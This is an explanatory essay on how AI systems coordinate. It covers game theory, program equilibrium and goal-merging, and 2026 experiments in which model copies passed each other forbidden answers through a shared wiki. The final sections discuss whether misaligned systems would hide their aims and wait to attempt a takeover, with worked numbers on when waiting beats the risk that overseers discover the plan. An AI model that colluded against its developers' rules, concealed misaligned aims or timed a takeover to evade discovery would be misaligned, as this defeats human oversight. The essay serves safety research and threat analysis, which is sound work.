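# Coordination among AI systems: how it changes their strategy, what it shows overseers, and how it affects the pace of deployment

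## What it means for AI systems to coordinate

AI systems coordinate when they choose their actions in light of one another's. The theory comes largely from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues) still described groups of advanced AI agents as rare, or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses. By late 2026, developers were running hundreds or thousands of copies of one language model at once (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, *More than Independent*, 2026), and some of those copies had worked together in ways their developers did not intend.

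### Models, instances and agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights but have different tasks and memories.

An agent is an AI model that is given a task and tools and can take many steps without a person directing each one. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or an email account. The line between an AI system and an agent is not always clear, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, but an agent acts in the world, and other agents can respond to its actions.

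Much coordination among agents is sanctioned, meaning that somebody set it up on purpose. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a project whose researchers gave a handful of agents a shared goal and let them pursue it through group chat, email and shared documents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more practical case, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings on a common forum.

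Coordination is unsanctioned when the developers meant the agents to work separately. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) applies the term to several cases, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents turned an internal software store into a message board. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participating agents and that their developers, users or the public do not want. The two often occur together, but agents can also collude over a channel that their developer gave them for honest work. Unsanctioned coordination is not always collusion either, since agents that should be working alone can share a tip that nobody minds.

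### With messages and without

The most obvious way for agents to coordinate is to send each other messages. They can also coordinate through a shared environment, where one agent saves a file, posts a price or edits a page, and the others see the change and adjust. Finally, agents can coordinate without leaving a trace if each predicts what the others will do and acts on that prediction.

Economists call collusion explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not, and the same terms apply to coordination in general. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI. Agents can communicate in ways very unlike human speech, and two agents may act alike simply because the same process shaped them.

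People are quite good at coordinating by predicting each other's choices. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where two people should meet in New York if they had forgotten to name a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. An option that stands out to everyone in this way is called a focal point, or Schelling point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a numerical version in which two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

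The same researchers put such questions to more than 20 language models and compared the answers with those of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often did as well as people or better, but on the Nottingham questions, people who were trying to match each other did clearly better than the models, apparently because the obvious answer depended on culture. Longer reasoning did not help the models and sometimes made them worse. One model would reason at length and then choose the first option in a list, even though the experimenters had shuffled it. Models from the same family matched each other far more often than models in mixed groups did.

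Tan and colleagues built a game around that last effect. Copies of one model take the same four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes hold only two of the answers. The answers are random numbers, so no copy can know them from training. All the copies can write on a common wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can read a page only by typing its exact title. In the prompt, the researchers forbid sharing answers and don't tell the copies that the other players are copies too.

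Even so, with two copies in the game, a copy that lacked an answer found it on the other copy's page and used it 17% of the time, averaged over five models. With 128 copies, this rose to 56%. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, about half of all the titles restated the question. Larger groups do better because a reader needs to pick the same title as only one of the many copies that hold the answer. In the largest groups, the wiki itself also mattered, since some copies posted more readily after reading a page where many others had already written.

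Shared weights therefore give copies a way to find each other, but models vary widely in how much they use it. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for one model to 93% for another. In games of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers while the rule forbade it. When the experimenters deleted the rule, the copies settled on a single title and passed answers in 55% of cases, so they had been able to coordinate even while the rule was in place.

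### Two games

Whether agents have any reason to coordinate depends on what each stands to gain. Two small games cover a surprising amount of the ground.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Staying silent is called cooperating, because it helps the other suspect, and confessing is called defecting. Each entry in the table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second. Higher numbers are better, and they can represent anything a player pursues, including a score on a task.

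| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in either case, and the same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

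The stag hunt looks similar but has a different structure. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice. In one both hunt stag, in the other both hunt hare, and in either case neither hunter wants to switch. Both prefer the stag, but hunting it is risky because it succeeds only if the other hunter does the same. If *p* is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare yields 3 for certain, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. If each hunter thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal, both will hunt hare.

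Economists call it cheap talk when players can talk before they act but nothing binds them to what they say. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, propose two tests for whether a listener should believe a stated plan. A statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests, because a speaker who is believed gains by defecting and wants the other player to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. In the stag hunt, "I will hunt stag" does better. A speaker who is believed wants to follow through, and one who secretly intends to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other player does, so it gains nothing by lying.

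That verdict depends on the payoffs. The game theorist Robert Aumann considered a version in which hunting rabbits pays 8 if the other hunter goes after the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. A rabbit hunter now gains by misleading the other into hunting the stag, and Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

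Experiments with people broadly support this contrast. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had students play both games for ten rounds against changing partners. In one condition, one student in each pair could announce a move before most rounds. The announcements raised the share of pairs that coordinated in the stag hunt from 51% to 84%. In the prisoner's dilemma, they raised the share of cooperative choices from 22% to 40%, which is more than theory predicts, but most choices were still defections. Reliable cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma takes something stronger than talk, such as repeated play in which players can punish a defection later, or an agreement that neither side can break.

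### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the ways groups of agents go wrong by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. In the report's example, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following US practice, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

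Agents whose goals partly differ are in conflict when they end up with an outcome that could be better for at least one of them and worse for none. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a small example. A larger example in the report comes from an earlier benchmark called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

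Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition or independence. For example, profit margins at German petrol stations with a single local rival rose by 28% after pricing software spread.

Progress in AI may affect miscoordination, conflict and collusion differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, where the agents' aims are at odds with the result people want and greater ability can make things worse. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Anderson points out that an agent trained to defer to its group will collude more easily, while one trained to resist other agents may insist on its own task and come into conflict with them over it.

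### How AI systems differ from people

The two games are not specific to machines, and most of what economists know about how they are played comes from studying humans. AI agents are unusual players, mainly because so many of them are copies of one another.

Copies of an AI system behave more alike than groups of people usually do. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game together, 18 of them gave their code branch exactly the same name. This similarity helps agents meet at a focal point, but it is harmful when each should be doing something different. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with automated requests. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different developers.

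Similarity between players may also give them a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other player is a near-copy that will make the same choice with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then yields 3*q* on average. Defecting yields 1 if the copy also defects and 5 if it doesn't, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is therefore better on average when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this argument and the standard reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still yields more whatever the copy does. Philosophers have not settled which argument is right.

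Copies agree more than 71% of the time in at least one setting. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examined a game in which one player wins by matching the other and the other wins by differing, so both should be unpredictable. Two ideal players in the first role would agree half the time. Separate runs of the same model, reasoning over the same prompt, agreed at least 83% of the time in that role, with one exception among the models and games tested. When given a source of random numbers, several models agreed only about half the time. But a high rate of agreement only shows what copies usually do, while the argument for cooperating requires that a copy that chose differently could expect its twin to have done so too. Similarity also doesn't lead to cooperation on its own. When Anthropic had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with communication, they all settled on the same strategy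 and all defected at the same moment.

Shared training has weaker effects of the same kind. Hammond and colleagues suggest that models built from a common base may find it easier to reason about one another. The effect weakens between unrelated models. In the quiz game, copies of Qwen and Gemma mostly chose their own model's favourite titles, and mixed groups had fewer answers in common than the average of the two unmixed groups.

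Agents can also exchange and read far more text than people can in the same time, which makes a shared message board a powerful tool for them. A developer can stop an instance and start another from the same weights within moments, and the new instance may not remember anything the old one promised. Human cooperation relies heavily on memory and reputation, but agents, as Anthropic observes, have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

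These differences bear on three questions. The first is whether the ability to coordinate changes what AI systems choose to do. An agent that expects thousands of copies to join it may try things it would never attempt alone, or may wait until the others are ready. The second is whether coordination shows overseers what AI systems can do or hides it from them. Overseers are the people and institutions responsible for watching and correcting these systems. Most capability tests still examine one agent at a time. The third is whether the prospect of coordinated agents gives developers, who are also watching their rivals, a reason to release new systems earlier or to delay them.

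## Early theory: how programs could make agreements they cannot break, 2004 to 2019

Talk alone rarely secures cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so people sign contracts. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats a contract as a conditional commitment, because each party agrees to honour it if the other does. But somebody still has to notice and punish breaches. Software might remove that need if each player hands its decision to a program and the programs can read each other before they act, because the code that states a player's promise also carries it out.

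### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers programmers who submit their programs to a shared computer. It builds on the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Either programmer could submit a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

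The table shows what this matching program earns against two simpler ones, with the same payoffs as before.

| Program submitted | Column: matching | Column: always cooperate | Column: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: matching** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: always cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: always defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Column has submitted the matching program. Row gets 3 by submitting it too, but at most 1 by submitting any other text, because Column's program would then defect. Column is in the same position, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The payoffs of the original game are unchanged, but Row can no longer change its move without changing the text that Column's program reads.

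Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 1 against a program that always defects. Readable programs can enforce an agreement, but the players still have to choose one from many. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. In this game that minimum is 1. Row's program could therefore always cooperate while Column's cooperates half the time, which gives Row 1.5 on average and Column 4. Row would accept this if the alternative were 1.

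The matching program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Both then get 1 instead of 3. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never cooperate, however similar their intentions.

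### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so they can state a claim about what a program will do as a claim about arithmetic.

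FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it as long as the axioms prove only true statements. It's less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule.

Two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a system of axioms that can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. In the argument below, Row and Column both play FairBot, R stands for "Row cooperates", and C stands for "Column cooperates".

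1. Row's code makes R true if C is provable, and Column's code makes C true if R is provable. The axioms are strong enough to prove both facts from the code.
2. So if R and C are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of the joint statement "R and C" contains a proof of each half. So if "R and C" is provable, "R and C" is true.
4. The axioms can prove step 3, and step 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "R and C" in place of P. So the axioms prove "R and C".
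5. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable, and combining the two gives a proof of P. By assumption, if P is provable then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is what L states. The system has now proved L, so L is provable and P follows.

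The result depends on what the programs try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also examines a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this seemingly more trusting program defect against each other, because the same reasoning now produces a proof of defection. The program cooperates with a version of FairBot, which defects against it.

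FairBot solves the problem of trivial differences, because it cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages and even with some that use different axioms. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

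A real program has to stop searching at some point. Versions of Löb's theorem exist for searches with a limit on proof length, and two FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But the searches are impractically long. Duclaux and colleagues never ran them, and instead proved theorems about what their programs would do and checked those theorems by computer. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, in which the top three entries ignored the code and played at random.

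If two programs each run the other to see what it does, they will call each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by adding chance. With a small probability, say 5%, the program simply cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, when one program cooperates without simulating, and every level above copies that cooperation. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

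### Merging goals

Programs in equilibrium still have separate aims, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that AI systems could combine theirs. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares two ways for companies to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the larger company has more trouble getting its staff to serve its owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, two of which could create a third to act for both.

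The proposal assumes that each system has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. Suppose systems A and B together control 100 data centres and want to use them for different purposes. If they fought, they would destroy 20 and divide the rest according to their strength, 48 to A and 32 to B. Instead they build a successor whose utility function is 0.6 times A's plus 0.4 times B's, with the weights matching their bargaining power. Suppose also that each system's utility is the logarithm of the number of data centres used for its purposes, so each extra one matters less than the last. If A's purposes get *x* data centres, the successor maximises 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(100 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 60. A's purposes therefore get 60 data centres and B's get 40, more than either system would get by fighting.

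The weights don't always produce a split that both sides would accept. If every data centre were worth the same to its user, the sum would be 0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*), or 40 + 0.2*x*, and the successor would give all 100 to A. B would refuse, and the two would need some other arrangement, such as choosing the weights by lottery. Merging makes a deal much easier to enforce, but the parties still have to bargain over its terms.

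The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they used with people. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) replies that systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect people.

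Dai also argued that corrigible systems, which let people shut them down or change how they work, would have trouble merging with systems that are not corrigible. A non-corrigible system has little reason to put its resources into a successor that the other system's developer can switch off, and a successor that nobody can switch off is no longer corrigible. If merging brings a large advantage, corrigible systems will lose ground to those that can merge freely. Developers who want safe systems to stay competitive would therefore also have to preserve those systems' ability to coordinate, which conflicts with trying to make AI safer by limiting coordination.

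### Reading a neural network

The theory is about programs that others can read. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, which nobody knows how to read in the same way. One sceptic compared AI systems inspecting each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Language models also have no explicit utility function to put into a weighted sum.

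Defenders of Dai's argument reply that systems could negotiate a successor with compromise aims without writing either side's aims as a formula. They add that systems whose goals were easy to isolate would gain from merging and outcompete the rest. Both replies are predictions. A more practical answer is for a model to write a short, readable program that plays on its behalf.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They first tested comprehension by giving models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. To prevent models from recognising famous strategies, they removed the comments and replaced the names. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, was right 88% of the time. When they scrambled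 every identifier in the code, it was still right 84% of the time.

The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs, which could read each other, played ten rounds of the game. Before writing its next program, each agent could study its opponent's last one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

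The agents paid close attention to each other's code. From the second stage on, a judging model classed only 9.9% of their strategic responses as independent of the opponent's previous program. But the programs soon stopped reading their opponents' code during play. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could take over and persist. In a harder game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain score maximisers displaced both.

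This is good evidence that models can understand and respond to readable strategies, but weaker evidence for program equilibrium. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without reading any code, and models' training data includes a great deal of writing about it. Tennenholtz's result was about a single round, with no later round in which to punish defection.

Glass had players submit strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. In each encounter, one player holds a sum of money and either splits it or keeps it all. A language model reads both documents and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Among nine strategies, the winner shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always kept everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Two other models agreed with the original judge on 96% and 98% of the decisions.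 When two players would each share only if the other would, sharing and keeping are both logically consistent, and the judging model chose sharing. Its judgement therefore produced the cooperation that FairBot gets from Löb's theorem.

Some models cooperate with even less information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, after telling them how similar their decisions were to the other player's. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, and not at all at 100%. So models can cooperate even when they can't read each other's weights, but whether a similarity score leads them to do so depends heavily on the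 model. Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that the researchers had generated from random noise.

### Trusting what a partner shows

A system can show its partner one program and run another. Tennenholtz avoided this problem by assuming a shared computer that runs exactly what the players submit, and Glass's judge likewise applied the documents it was given. Without such an arrangement, deception may be easier for software than for people, because a program that breaks an agreement can copy itself elsewhere and hide.

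Duclaux and colleagues consider a case in which each player can always swap its program for another that looks the same to its partner but makes a different move. They show that the equilibria in which each player submits one definite program then lead only to outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a partner's program doesn't fully solve the problem, because the program can behave well on the test inputs and differently on the rest.

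They also took eight simple programs and varied their transparency, meaning how much each could learn about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). At one level of caution, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would have cooperated with under full information. At that level, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

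Supporters of merging have suggested that the two systems could get round this problem by agreeing on a design for a successor, building it at a site that both monitor, and handing over their resources in small steps. Neither would have to prove anything about its own code, because both could inspect the new system as they built it. This seems plausible for systems that control physical sites and have time to spare. It's harder to picture for the agents of 2026, which run on computers that their developers own. Duclaux and colleagues see that dependence as an opportunity. When a developer uses one agent to check another, cooperation between them is collusion, and the developer can limit what each can learn about the other.

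### How much better than people?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, accepts that AI systems will coordinate but disputes how well they will do it when it matters. He expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, and he thinks people will probably hand over control when AI systems are only modestly better at it than humans. Power would then concentrate step by step, giving people time to notice and respond, and more capable successors would deal with any problem of flawless coordination. He also doubts that copies of a model will automatically act as one, since they may be trained differently after the initial stage and each may care about its own situation. Engineers already combine models by averaging their weights, but Barnett doubts that this reliably combines their goals.

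His critics answer that gradual improvement can still end with systems that act as a single agent, and that people often see a danger coming and fail to stop it, as with climate change. They also question how much coordination a takeover would need, since the Spanish conquistadors fought one another while conquering the Americas. If flawless coordination can't be remedied once AI systems are in charge, leaving the problem to successors is risky.

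Much of this depends on whether coordination grows smoothly, and the evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it does. In Tan and colleagues' quiz game, copies shared answers far more often in larger groups, though the models were unchanged. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, a very small gain in transparency moved whole populations from defection to cooperation. Both settings are artificial, and neither involves merging or a contest for power. But they suggest that steady improvement in what agents know about each other, or just more copies, could suddenly change what they do together. Barnett's argument holds only if the change is slow enough for people to react.

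## Would coordinated AI systems wait before acting? The argument from 2020

Barnett's argument that people will have time to react assumes they will see trouble coming. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a reason to think they might not. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend, and a capable one might hide those aims until it could act on them successfully. People might still learn of the problem from a warning shot, a harmful or alarming but recoverable event that comes before a worse one. Hubinger thought misaligned systems with shared goals probably wouldn't produce one, because they could coordinate and wait.

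Writers in this debate often use words like "fear" and "want". The legal scholar Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that readers can take these words as metaphors, because the arguments apply to any system that acts as if it had such attitudes.

### Why a system might act too soon

Suppose a misaligned system isn't sure whether it could escape human control. Waiting would give it time to gather resources and learn more. But another system with different goals might act before it does, or its developer might replace it with a model that has different goals. A system that expects to lose its chance may act now, even if it will probably fail, and a failed attempt would be a warning shot.

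Shared goals largely remove both pressures. If another system acts first, it pursues the same ends, and a replacement with the same goals will carry on where the old model stopped. Coordination lets the systems pick the best moment and all act at once. Hubinger expected that to be much harder for people to recover from than one system's failed attempt.

Hubinger expected advanced systems to be alike, mostly for economic reasons. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can run many copies. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Most organisations would rather license such a system than train their own. A government that insisted on its own would probably copy a method that had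 already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would also use each generation of models to help build the next, and a misaligned model could pass on its goals. All this could happen even if progress were gradual and many developers were competing.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected systems to share algorithms but not necessarily goals, because developers fine-tune models (train them further) for very different tasks. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly changes which task it does and leaves its underlying aims the same. Shah also pointed out that even identical systems can conflict if their goals refer to themselves. For example, two copies that each aim to keep running conflict when there is room for only one. Hubinger expected copies to settle such conflicts fairly easily. But a system that aims for its own survival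 gains little from a successor that aims only for its own, so such goals would bring back the pressure to act early.

### Other ways people could be warned

Shah listed five ways people might get a warning. The table gives them alongside the effect Hubinger expected shared goals to have.

| Source of the warning | Effect of shared goals, according to Hubinger |
|---|---|
| A system too crude to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, and it becomes clear that more capable versions would deceive people | Unclear, but this isn't really a warning shot for deception |
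| A misaligned but incompetent system tries to deceive people, and they catch it | Less likely, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle |
| A competent misaligned system expects replacement and tries a plan that will probably fail | Less likely, because its replacement will probably have similar goals |
| A person shows convincingly that a system is misaligned | None, but this isn't a warning shot, because the system hasn't done any harm |
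| Another AI system shows it | Less likely, because the other system is probably misaligned too |

Shah agreed about the last row but thought shared goals would make little difference to the others, unless the whole group's abilities jumped suddenly. Some of this disagreement was over what counts as a warning shot. Shah included anything that could bring experts to a consensus, even a discovery in a laboratory. Hubinger required obvious harm in the real world, and likened the difference to studying reactor meltdowns in a lab versus having Chernobyl as an example.

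The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended Hubinger's conclusion without relying on a sudden jump. Kokotajlo distinguished three abilities that could each improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If systems become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, they will hold back until they can win, and the first attempt people see will succeed. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny may keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown slowly for months.

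Shah accepted that people might never see a failed takeover, but didn't think this mattered much. People deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, and Shah expected AI systems to do the same. For example, a system might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money. Kokotajlo replied that the company would probably shut that system down, so a system with longer-term plans would have reason to leave the money alone.

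Shah then estimated the probability of each kind of warning, assuming that abilities grow without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of such harm do much of the work. Shah gave a 95% chance of minor deception that mostly damages trust, such as an assistant pretending not to know how to use a scheduling tool. The other estimates were 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement; 60% for a major attack, such as blowing up a building; and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

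These estimates are compatible with much of Hubinger's argument. Systems that plan far ahead and share goals may well wait, while cruder systems cause smaller incidents, as agents had done by late 2026. Kokotajlo thought small incidents would make people only moderately more careful, whereas Shah expected them to make a large difference.

### When waiting pays

The case for waiting depends heavily on what happens to a system that waits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a misaligned system has a 10% chance of achieving its aims if it acts now and a 60% chance if it acts later, when it has more resources. Failure is worth nothing to it.

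If the system can't coordinate and has only a 10% chance of still being in place later, waiting is worth 10% of 60%, or 6%. It does better by acting now, which has a 10% chance of success. If every other system and every successor shares its goals, it doesn't matter which of them is in place later, and waiting is worth the full 60%. Two rivals with different goals could also agree to act together later and split the gains equally. If something binds them both to the deal, such as a successor built to serve both, waiting is worth 30% to each.

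Making these arrangements might expose them. If overseers have probability *r* of discovering and stopping the plan, waiting is worth 60(1 − *r*)% with shared goals. That is more than 10% as long as *r* is below five sixths (about 83%). For the two rivals, the limit is two thirds.

| Situation | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the risk of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 6% | Acting now is always better |
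| Shared goals | 60% | 83% |
| Different goals, binding equal split | 30% | 67% |

On these numbers, coordination is worthwhile unless it is very risky. But a system on its own would also wait if it had more than a one in six chance of staying in place, because 60% of one sixth is 10%. Developers who often replace models with differently trained ones therefore make early, clumsy attempts more likely. Those attempts are dangerous, but people can also learn from them.

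The example assumes that the chance of success rises with time, but people's defences might improve faster than the systems do. It also leaves out two possibilities. Overseers might discover the systems' aims during the wait, even if the systems made no arrangements. A failed early attempt might also lead to a crackdown that hurts every system with the same goals, which would strengthen the case for waiting. Real systems would also have to guess their chances, which the system in the example knows exactly.

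### The winner's curse

In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. A similar effect could make premature attacks by AI systems likely, because the system that most overrates its chances will be the first to act. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), names the idea after a player in a video of an online game who charges at the monsters while the rest of the team is still planning.

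In titotal's first simulation, 1,000 hostile systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare for an attack that would probably succeed. The correct answer is 10 years. The estimates average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of them fall between 8 and 12. But the system with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years. With only 10 systems, the most common time is about 7.5 years. Each system has an even chance of underestimating the time it needs, so the chance that none does, and the first attack isn't premature, is one in eight for 3 systems and about one in 1,000 for 10.

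In a second simulation, developers release new systems over five years. Later systems need less time to prepare and estimate it more accurately, but the early ones have a head start. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and the median attacker is 7.6 years too early. titotal found a case where the AI systems win. If early systems think they need about 100 years, they are still preparing when much better ones arrive, and the better ones attack successfully. When titotal cut the early systems' preparation time to 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

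A reckless system can also ruin the plans of patient ones. In the timing example, suppose a group of systems shares goals, but each member has an independent 1% chance of acting too soon and ruining the plan for everyone. With 100 other members, there is a 37% chance that none of them does so, and waiting is worth 22%. With 200, the chance falls to 13% and waiting is worth only 8%, less than acting now. A system that works this out may act early because it expects another to do so. titotal makes the related argument that even systems that reason well can't be sure that their partners do. They could try to police the reckless ones, but people might notice.

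Independence is a big assumption, and it doesn't fit Hubinger's scenario well. A thousand copies of one model, looking at the same evidence, may all make nearly the same estimate, so the group behaves more like one forecaster than a thousand. That makes a premature attack less likely, but a single unbiased forecaster is still too early half the time, and the copies may all make the same mistake. But copies with different tasks and memories would see different evidence, so their estimates would vary more.

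Developers also affect which AI system acts first. If their safeguards stop weak attempts and become less effective only gradually as systems become more capable, the first attempt that gets past them will come from a stronger system and be more likely to succeed. People would then be warned only if developers noticed the blocked attempts and told others about them.

### Allies with different goals

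Hubinger's argument is simplest when the systems share goals, but systems with different goals might also wait if they could make a deal. Some people hope to prevent such deals by playing AI systems off against each other. Two systems that are misaligned in different ways have no loyalty to each other, so people could reward each for reporting on the other.

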